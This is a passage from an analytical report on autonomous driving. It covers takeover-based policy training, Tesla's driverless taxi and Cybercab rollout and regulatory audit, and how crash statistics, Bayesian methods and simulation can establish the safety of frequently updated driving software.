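| DTCCL | Drivers on city buses | Over 2,500 scenes from past takeovers, overall score | 44.6 | 51.5 | 69.7 |
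| Earlier corrections | Drivers and safety testers | 587 rebuilt scenes, share passed | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

In TakeAD, the program takes over for two seconds whenever it predicts a collision or its steering differs too much from the policy's. The policy first imitates the program, as in DAgger. Further training then makes the program's action more likely and the policy's own choice less likely, which imitation alone does poorly. The gains levelled off after four rounds. Liu and colleagues blame the underlying network, which can locate a traffic light but not recognise its colour, and more takeovers cannot supply that missing information. Since the teacher was a program given the exact position of everything, the experiment doesn't show how well a policy learns from people.

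Yang and colleagues filtered out needless takeovers by replaying each event with the original policy and keeping the 756 in which it failed consistently. This can catch failures that DRARL's filter would miss, such as one in which the bus planned to drive through a red light that its own perception software had detected. But their headline gain of 48.6% does not match their results table, where the scores give a gain of about 35% over plain retraining and 56% over the original policy.

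Ren and colleagues had the most realistic training data, from 11,162 takeovers. When they trained the network only to imitate what happened in them, it improved overall but got slightly worse at handling cars that cut in and at passing obstacles when there was oncoming traffic. The network learns to react late if the correction came late, and it can learn to abandon a good manoeuvre if the correction was needless.

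To fix this, the team shifts the human's correction forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds and adds variations on the network's own plans. A second network scores all these paths. The best one replaces the recorded path only if it scores clearly higher, and only in the six seconds before a takeover. About a third of the paths in that window changed. When the team relaxed these limits, 78% changed and the success rate fell by two percentage points, so the second network was not reliable enough to replace recorded paths freely.

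All four teams measured their gains in simulation. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, the other cars kept to their recorded paths whatever the simulated car did. The improved network still failed in 18% of the scenes, and in almost half of those where it had to pass an obstacle against oncoming traffic. The scenes were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates don't measure performance in ordinary driving, but they show that a policy can still need more corrections after learning from thousands.

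### When the teacher leaves

These methods improve a policy only while a person or a better-informed program corrects it, which complicates a plan to remove people. Corrections also become scarcer as the policy improves. Over six billion miles, a necessary takeover every 1,000 miles yields six million corrections, while one every million miles yields only 6,000, and these concern the rarest and most varied problems.

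The people who correct the policy need not sit in the driverless car or work for the company. Tesla's taxis can drive alone while its customers go on correcting similar software in their own cars. Waymo uses a model, the Critic, to search its logs for poor driving, and a simulator can supply practice as well. But under Tesla's plan, over a million people who pay to supervise the software still help improve it. A model such as the Critic could replace them only if it detected mistakes that the policy missed, and both models may wrongly classify the same flood as passable.

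### Tesla's taxis without a monitor

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with ten to twelve cars and an employee in each as a monitor. It counts driverless miles from 22 January 2026. Tesla (2026) reports that it added three cities in Florida in July, and that over the summer it removed the monitors from most cars outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's permit rules still require them.

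Tesla's reported driverless total then grew quickly, from 380,000 miles on 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) to 1 million on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By 18 October it had passed 3.1 million, according to *Robotaxi Tesla*, TecnoAndroid's Italian summary of Tesla's safety page.

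On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this includes supervised driving. The driverless total had roughly tripled in the 45 days before 18 October. If it tripled again in the next 45 days, it would have reached about 9.6 million on 2 December, so all 10 million could be driverless. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

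Most of Tesla's driverless experience up to 18 October came from one city:

| City | Driverless miles |
|---|---|
| Austin | 2,118,015 |
| Dallas | 608,130 |
| Houston | 225,964 |
| Orlando | 61,053 |
| Tampa | 53,117 |
| Miami | 46,262 |

About 862,000 of these miles were at night and 113,000 in rain. In early September the service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., whereas for much of the previous year it had run from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m. By the second half of October, rides in Austin ran until midnight. Tesla reports no injuries in its driverless miles, but three million miles is a short distance for judging serious crashes.

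If Tesla believed its policy could already drive anywhere, it would have little technical reason to restrict where the service runs or stop it at midnight. Teslarati reports that Tesla held back a large expansion until more of version 15 was ready. According to AllMind's transcript of the July 2026 earnings call, chief executive Elon Musk gave another reason for caution, saying that injuring even one person would make regulators clamp down immediately. Limiting the service is a sensible way to introduce a new technology, but the service is still Level 4, with a limited design domain.

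### The Cybercab and the federal audit

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. By December it was also running in Dallas, and Tesla had announced that it would start in Miami. A passenger can press a button to stop the car and speak to an operator, but nobody inside can take over the driving, so the design rules out a human backup on board.

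The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit the same day. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 cars and examines how Tesla determined that they meet federal vehicle standards, including how far it relied on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that NHTSA is rewriting several standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, but that the old ones stay in force until it finishes.

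The brake standard is the most obvious difficulty, because it requires that a driver can work the brakes by foot. A week after opening the audit, the regulator sent Tesla 21 questions, according to *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*, a Czech news article on volny.centrum.cz. One was whether Tesla had fitted a wheel and pedals for the certification tests and then removed them. Amazon's Zoox had chosen a slower route for its own taxi without a steering wheel. It obtained an exemption from parts of eight standards, which limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year.

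Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked the regulator to keep the whole reply confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information. The regulator has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, the regulator is examining the vehicle rather than its software, so the audit won't settle whether the car drives safely. The Cybercab could fail because it lacks a pedal, even though its computer doesn't need one, or it could pass and still drive into deep water. Texas has required authorisation for commercial driverless cars since May 2026. The operator must ensure, among other things, that the car can reach a minimal risk condition, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab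 nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích*.

### What Level 5 requires

A car without a steering wheel can still fall short of Level 5. Tesla's guide for emergency crews describes the Cybercab as operating on city streets, rural roads and highways in "moderate rain, fog, or snow", according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. That design domain is broad, but the restriction to moderate weather makes the system Level 4.

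SAE's J3016 standard reserves Level 5 for a system that can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. Its designers cannot exclude night, snow or unmapped villages.

A Level 5 car may stop somewhere safe and wait when conditions are too bad for any driver to manage. J3016 gives white-out snowstorms, flooded roads and glare ice as examples. The Level 5 standard would therefore have required the taxi in San Antonio to recognise that it couldn't cross the flood, and to stop.

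Manufacturers assign Level 5, like the lower levels, according to what they designed the system to do, so the label does not certify that a car is safe. A Level 5 car could crash more often than human drivers do, while a Level 4 car that does not operate in heavy snow could crash far less often. A Level 5 car may also still get human help, because J3016 allows a remote assistant to advise cars at both Level 4 and Level 5.

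### Predictions and what followed

John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, told a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraints. Waymo has since grown from the suburbs of Phoenix to ten major cities, and still restricts where its cars go and in what weather. Krafcik's claim has held so far, but eight years is not enough to prove that it always will.

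In July 2020 Musk told a conference in Shanghai that Tesla would complete the basic functionality for Level 5 that year. Level 5 means that nobody has to supervise the car, though "basic functionality" is loose enough that it could perhaps cover software that attempts every part of a trip under supervision. Almost six years later, Tesla still stated in a footnote in its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) that its customer software requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

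Musk was more specific in October 2025, when he expected Tesla to remove safety drivers from large parts of Austin by the end of that year and to operate in eight to ten metropolitan areas, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary* (2025). Longport notes that he had earlier aimed to reach half the US population. Tesla began counting driverless miles three weeks after the deadline, and most of the monitors did not leave until the following summer. In July 2026 the service covered seven areas, and in one of them a person was still at the wheel.

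CapEdge's *TSLA* (2025) records Musk saying on the same call that millions of Teslas already on the road would become fully self-driving "with a software update". When version 15 began to reach customers in November 2026, they were still supervising it. On 4 September 2026 Elluswamy made a more modest forecast, that taxis would be running 24 hours a day in the "next month or so", but six weeks later rides in Austin still ended at midnight.

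Tesla has predicted the direction of change better than the dates. It now carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel, which many critics doubted it could do with cameras alone. But it has expanded by adding cities and operating hours, as Waymo did. It has not yet made the sudden jump to driving everywhere that supporters of a general driving policy predict.

### What would show that a car can drive anywhere

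Nobody can test a car on every road in all weather, so a claim of Level 5 has to rest on a sample. Tesla's driverless miles are a poor sample for this purpose because they come from six cities, in two states, that the company chose. TecnoAndroid's summary of those miles gives no figure for snow.

Better evidence would come from places the policy had never seen. Suppose an outside examiner picks 300 places at random from the whole country and a random date for each, so that some trials fall in winter. The car drives 1,000 miles around each place, with a safety driver on board and no local data or tuning. If the safety driver never has to step in, the examiner can be 95% confident that the car would fail such a trial in fewer than about 1% of places. That would strongly support the claim that the policy needs no city-by-city engineering.

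The test would still provide little evidence about rare, severe mistakes. A car that made one dangerous error every million miles would have about a 74% chance of completing all 300 trials without one. The examiner would also need to stage some conditions that nobody could drive through, such as deep water at night, to see whether the car stops in time.

Supporters can reply that people need to pass only one short test before they may drive in all conditions. It seems unfair to require tests in 300 random places for a computer that has been trained over millions of miles.

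The driving test for people can be short because examiners already know a lot about human drivers. Millions have passed similar tests, and their later crash records are known. Someone who can read signs and judge gaps in traffic almost certainly also knows not to drive into a wall, but an examiner would have to check this for a network, as the printed wall in Fail2Drive showed.

Networks could build up a comparable record. If ten releases behaved in new cities as their short trials had predicted, a short trial of the eleventh would deserve more trust. Licensing authorities don't fully trust the short test for people either. Many American states bar newly licensed teenagers from driving late at night and lift the ban after some months. A company follows much the same practice when it starts in good weather and adds night, rain and snow as its record grows. Its car remains at Level 4 until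 the company lifts the last of those limits.

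## What crash records can prove about software that keeps changing

A company that lets its cars drive at night and in rain and snow as their driving record grows is treating miles driven as evidence of safety. Whether those miles can replace a proof depends on how rare the harm is and whether the car still runs the software that drove them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance *r* of causing a death in every mile, and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it covers *n* miles without a death is

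(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

The larger *r* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *r* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value solves e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, and

r ≈ 3/n.

This gives the 95% upper bound of 3/*n*, often called the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower. The 3 becomes 4.7 if one death occurs and 6.3 if two occur.

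*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were no worse, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence before the cars went on sale. Fleets have since grown, and Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months.

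It takes much longer to show that a car is *safer* than human drivers. The RAND method requires about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance, and the safer cars about 43. Over a much shorter distance, chance alone could easily produce a 20% difference.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives Mobileye's estimate for a stricter target, with 30 billion miles of driving needed to show a 99.9% improvement. That is the distance a car covers in a billion hours at 30 miles an hour, and the target is one death in that time. The estimate is on the low side, since a car that exactly met the target would on average cause one death over that distance. Applying the rule of three to a rate a thousand times below RAND's gives 275 billion miles, which would take Waymo's present fleet over 1,300 years to drive.

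### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated page of crash statistics, reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Rider-only miles are those driven on public roads with no human driver or safety monitor in the car.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
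|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Chance could easily have made that count one or seven. Waymo therefore publishes 95% confidence intervals, a standard way to give the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For three crashes, that range runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. The range for injury crashes is narrower, between 79% and 85%, because there were about 183 of them.

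The largest reduction is at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes against a predicted 404. The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, with 88 against a predicted 169, a 48% reduction. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### The human benchmark

Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance from police crash records and estimates of total traffic in the counties where its cars operate. It excludes freeway crashes and traffic, then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also adjusts the number of injury crashes to account for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. It does not make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

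The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's page gives national rates for 2022 of 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the 1.9 makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

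Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have covered too few miles on them. It therefore can't support a claim about freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven into closed work zones. It also doesn't cover snow, which is rare in all five places. Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

The confidence intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark, which more miles won't correct. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, arrived at 1.27 for the wider urban area. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5 in the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from its focus on the dense centre. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its benchmark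 but only 47% below the IIHS figure.

### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, uses a different method. Since 2021 a federal rule, the Standing General Order, has required operators of automated cars to report crashes. Until June 2025 it covered almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Teoh and colleagues read the operators' accounts of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%) of the 736 incidents that happened on public roads with the automation engaged.

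Driverless Waymo cars were in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas, again without freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

Sorting the incidents greatly affects the result. Of the 736 incidents, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars, and counting all 372 would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, making the cars look 83% worse than people. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" against Waymo. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

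Their data also help to explain the rear-end crashes, because better software can stop a car from hitting others but can do much less about a tailgater. In crashes between two vehicles, a Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles ran into a Waymo car from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one. The interval for that second figure runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so it may not be a real improvement.

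Automated cars could still provoke such crashes by braking abruptly. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types of crash across all operators, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the automated car hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit. Jang points out that abrupt braking would distort this ratio by adding to the times the car was hit. If abrupt braking were common, one might expect automated cars to be stationary at impact more often than human-driven cars, but in rear-end crashes they were stationary slightly less often.

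Another objection is that driverless cars often crash with nobody inside to be injured. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause an injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reply, because empty cars don't lower the count of airbag crashes.

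Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the human driver is far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers doesn't make a car "safe". A fairer standard is hard to construct because nobody has reliable figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims allow a slightly fairer comparison. Swiss Re, an insurer working with Waymo, compared the taxis with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those cars. This only partly answers the complaint, because some drivers of recent cars are drunk too.

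All of this evidence is about Waymo. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### The record on deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in the federal reports from 2021 to 2024, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of no deaths either. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 times per 50 million miles, the distance Waymo drove.

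Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is now almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths. It groups them with serious injuries and says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

The company also offers indirect evidence from simulations that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging about fatal crashes that people cause, but the sample contains no crash that only a computer would cause.

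### Tesla's crash reports

By February 2026 Tesla had filed 14 crash reports on its Austin taxis under the federal order. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) divides an estimated 800,000 miles by those 14 crashes and compares the result with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. Electrek had already made a similar calculation from nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, and TechSpot described the crash rate as nearly ten times that of human drivers.

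The same calculation would make Waymo look more dangerous than human drivers. Its driverless cars had 372 incidents in 50 million miles, or one every 134,000 miles, which is almost four times the human rate. Yet their rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

The comparison has at least three faults. It compares everything Tesla must report with only the human crashes reported to police. The human figure of one per 500,000 miles also appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. Counting vehicles would make it about one per 300,000 miles. Finally, the human figure is a national average that includes freeways. On ordinary roads in Austin, Teoh and colleagues found one crashed vehicle every 287,000 miles.

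If all 14 of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, its cars crashed about five times as often as people in Austin. If only 22% were, as in the IIHS sample, they crashed about as often as people. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because the federal order stopped requiring reports of many trivial contacts the same month Tesla's service opened. The crashes also happened even though the cars carried Tesla monitors whose job was to prevent them. These figures don't prove that Tesla's taxis were ten times worse than people, but they are still unfavorable to Tesla.

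By autumn 2026, federal records contained 43 crash reports on Tesla's taxis, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* gives a median speed before the crash of 1 mile an hour and a maximum of 29. In one crash, a Cybercab drove into a large, water-filled pothole in a car park at up to 5 miles an hour. Motorhead, a critical newsletter, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) that crashes have increased faster than miles. However, Tesla's total driverless miles grew about eightfold between late July and mid-October, while the number of reports roughly doubled. The reports also cover taxis with monitors on board, so nobody can work out a trend without mileage for the same cars and dates.

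Tesla's stronger evidence is its claim of no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have had about ten injury crashes over that distance. By the lower IIHS figure, they would have had about four, and the chance of having none would still be only about 1%. So if Tesla's count is complete, luck is an unlikely explanation. Easier driving might be a better explanation, since Tesla chose the streets and hours and decided when each car was ready to run without a monitor. The record shows almost nothing about serious injuries, because human drivers would have had only about 0.5 such crashes over the same distance.

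Federal data on Tesla's customer cars are a separate matter because a driver supervises the software, so the crashes reflect both. Motorhead counts 950 of these crashes with airbag deployments between January and September 2026. Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to the regulator alleging serious statistical problems in Tesla's own safety figures.

### What one release can show

Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven by a long series of software releases, though the calculations so far have treated each company's software as a single driver. Waymo combines the miles because splitting them by release would leave too few in each group, and it notes that most of them are recent. It also says that it uses its safety case, not these statistics, to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

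Suppose, for illustration, that each release lasted six weeks. At 4 million miles a week, it would cover 24 million miles. Even if nobody died, the rule of three would give only an upper bound of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 11 times the human rate. By then the next release would be on the road.

Evidence about less severe harm arrives much sooner. The table shows how far a release would have to drive without any events to establish, with 95% confidence, that it was better than the human benchmark.

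| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | About 3 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million | About 16 months |

A real fleet will have some minor injuries, so the first two rows are optimistic. Still, a company can find out within weeks whether a release injures people as often as human drivers do. If a release doubled Waymo's present injury rate, there would be about 32 injury crashes in six weeks instead of 16, and an analyst looking only at that release would probably notice.

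Pooling crash records across releases could easily hide a release that is worse than the others. Suppose good releases drive 250 million miles with 0.01 serious crashes per million, and then a release as bad as the average human driver drives 24 million miles. We would expect 2.5 serious crashes from the good releases and 5 from the bad one. The combined rate would be 0.027 per million miles, still 87% below the human benchmark.

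Some faults, such as driving past stopped school buses, may never show up in a crash rate at all.

### When evidence carries over

A company can use the crash record of one release as evidence about the next if it can justify a belief about how the two are related. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a way to calculate how much such a belief adds to confidence in the system's safety.

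With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The other 10% of belief could apply to many crash rates, so the method assigns it to whichever rate most weakens the final claim. When the record is clean, that rate is just above the highest rate the assessor would accept, because a car with that rate is the hardest to tell apart from an acceptable one.

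Write θ for the initial confidence, ε for the very low rate the engineers were aiming at, and *p* for the rate to rule out. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p* is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

With *p* set to the human death rate, this method reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles if θ = 0.9, and after 476 million if θ = 0.1. RAND's figure is 275 million.

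The saving depends on how well the 90% confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers have verified separately. But a car's safety layer usually relies on learned perception, so it would be hard to use that layer alone to justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement.

Zhao and colleagues then extend the method to an updated car. Suppose Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that Version B is no worse. The company needs more miles without a death to make the same claim about Version B.

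| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 5 weeks |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 42 weeks |

A company that released new software every six weeks could drive 19 million miles between releases, but not 170 million. At 80%, B needs more miles than A did because the assessor started with a strong belief about A, and that belief applies to B only through the much weaker claim that B is no worse. The same calculation applies when a company moves unchanged software to a new city.

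The argument now depends on whether each update has an 80% or a 99% chance of being harmless. A long history of harmless updates could justify the 99% figure, but the rule of three applies here too. If none of the last 50 releases had made the car worse, the chance that the next one does could still be as high as 6%. To get that down to 1%, a company would need about 300 harmless releases in a row, which would take almost 35 years at one every six weeks. Even if each update has a 99% chance of being harmless, and the chances are independent, the chance that all nine updates in a year are harmless is only about 91%.

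Regression tests can add confidence more quickly. Engineers keep a library of scenes, run every new release on them and look for any that the old version handled better. This is a good way to catch large mistakes before they reach the road. But by the rule of three, even a release that passes 30,000 scenes drawn at random from ordinary driving could still fail in one scene in 10,000, or once every 10,000 miles if a car meets one scene per mile. The tests also lose value if engineers repeatedly choose the candidate that scores best on the same library.

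Evidence about the brakes or a fixed safety layer holds up better after retraining, but Zhao and colleagues note that retraining changes the mistakes such a layer has to catch. For example, if the old policy cut corners when turning and the new one stops on railway crossings, a layer that always caught the first mistake may never have been tested on the second.

A falling trend is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) studied Waymo's disengagements over 51 months of road testing. They later argued that such trends are useful for planning tests but shouldn't be the basis for safety decisions. Anyone who extends the trend to the next release assumes that the release will be an improvement, which is what the company needs to show.

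The detail in a company's logs matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, it makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only the total of four failures would not distinguish an annoyance from a possible crash. They show that such coarse data can make even an assessor who tries to be cautious dangerously optimistic. This might happen with retrained software if an update turned both needless interventions into missed dangers, because the total would still be four.

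A company can also limit the harm while it gathers evidence by giving a release to a few cars first. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which each stage of a rollout depends on the results of earlier stages. If 5% of a fleet like Waymo's used the new release for a week, it would drive 200,000 miles. A release with ten times Waymo's present injury rate would cause one or two injury crashes in that time, instead of 27 if the whole fleet used it. A staged rollout takes longer, and some bad releases would pass the first stage by luck.

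### Simulation that concentrates on rare events

A simulator can run a new release through billions of miles before anyone rides in it, but most of those miles would be as uneventful as real ones. Engineers save time by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling.

Suppose a reckless driver cuts in front of the car once every 10,000 miles, and the car fails to avoid a crash in one of every 1,000 such cases. It then crashes once every 10 million miles. If the simulator produces a cut-in every 10 miles instead, the car crashes every 10,000 miles. Each simulated crash counts for only a thousandth of a real one, because cut-ins are 1,000 times too frequent. One million simulated miles would yield about 100 crashes, and

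100 × (1/1,000) / 1,000,000 = 1 crash per 10 million miles,

which is the right answer. Ordinary simulation would need a billion miles to produce as many crashes.

Real danger usually comes from several road users doing slightly unusual things in sequence, so engineers can't simulate it by just increasing a single parameter. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around the car to create the danger. The simulated drivers behave normally most of the time and make a hostile move when it is likely to create danger. Learning this is difficult because crashes are so rare that nearly all of the training data is uninformative. The team therefore removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined up the critical ones, which is what "dense" refers to. They reported that this speeds up testing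 by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

That speedup would be enough to test each release separately. At the lower end, 275,000 simulated miles would replace 275 million. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt. Adaptation is attractive for changing software because traffic trained to expose one release's weaknesses may miss the next one's. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites this line of work as showing that learned methods can actively expose failures.

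A fast simulation can still give the wrong crash rate. In the example, if the simulator assumes a reckless cut-in every 10,000 miles but they really happen every 2,000, the estimated crash rate is five times too low, however many miles the computer simulates. And if the simulator contains no floods, the simulated car will never drive into one. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need validated simulation models or detailed data.

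*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware, a freely available driving system, in simulated traffic with unusual events. It gave the planner the exact position of everything nearby, so perception mistakes played no part. The paper estimates 0.00416 crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, and describes this as about 2,000 times the human rate. Its human figure matches the national count of crashes rather than of vehicles in crashes. Counting vehicles, which is the fairer comparison for a single car, would put the gap nearer 1,300 times. The estimate alone can't show whether Autoware's planner is really that poor in difficult traffic or the simulated traffic is much more dangerous than a real street.

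One could test the simulator by having it predict the crash rate of a fleet with a known record. Waymo's record of about 183 injury crashes would be enough to check the predictions for common types of crash, such as rear-end collisions. But only about three of those crashes were serious, which is far too few to test the predictions for the rare disasters where engineers most need simulation.

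## Whether a person in the driver's seat can take over in time

A new release can be on the road for months before its crash record shows much about rare, severe mistakes. Until then, a person at the wheel might catch them. In the earlier formula for a human backup, the person prevents a share *dh* of errors, where *d* is the chance of learning of an error in time and *h* is the chance of then responding correctly. Experiments, crash investigations and test-driving logs give some idea of how large *d* and *h* are.

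### Why better automation makes supervision harder

Engineers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined how this affected operators in factories and aircraft, who had once worked the controls but now mostly watched a computer do it. Her central irony is that the more advanced a system is, the more its safety may depend on the operator, even though the operator has less to do.

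A person may fail to take over in time partly because skills fade without use. If a learned driving policy needs someone to take over every 1,000 miles, a person who travels 12,000 miles a year will practise about once a month, but if it needs this only every million miles, they will practise about once in 83 years. Taking over is also harder than ordinary driving because something has already gone wrong, so Bainbridge argued that the operator needs more skill than average at that moment. She also reported a worry that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned from manual work, and that later operators would not have those skills. Teenagers who learn to drive in cars that mostly drive themselves would be in the same position as those later operators.

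The operator also needs to know what is going on. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while a driver who looks up from a phone may have two seconds to work out what is happening.

Attention is the best-known problem. Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She relied on experiments in which Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and over a quarter after that. "Impossible" is too strong, since they still caught most of the jumps, and a road is more interesting than a blank dial. But a supervisor who missed a quarter of a car's dangerous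 mistakes would be a weak safeguard. Safety investigators use the term "automation complacency" for the tendency to stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time.

The obvious ways to keep operators alert have drawbacks. Inserting fake failures would work, but Bainbridge expected it to make operators stop trusting the system. Some factories made operators write down readings, but found that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She preferred regular practice, at the real controls or in a simulator, and concluded that the most successful automation may require the most training. Carmakers, however, sell highly capable software to people with no training beyond what they needed to pass an ordinary driving test.

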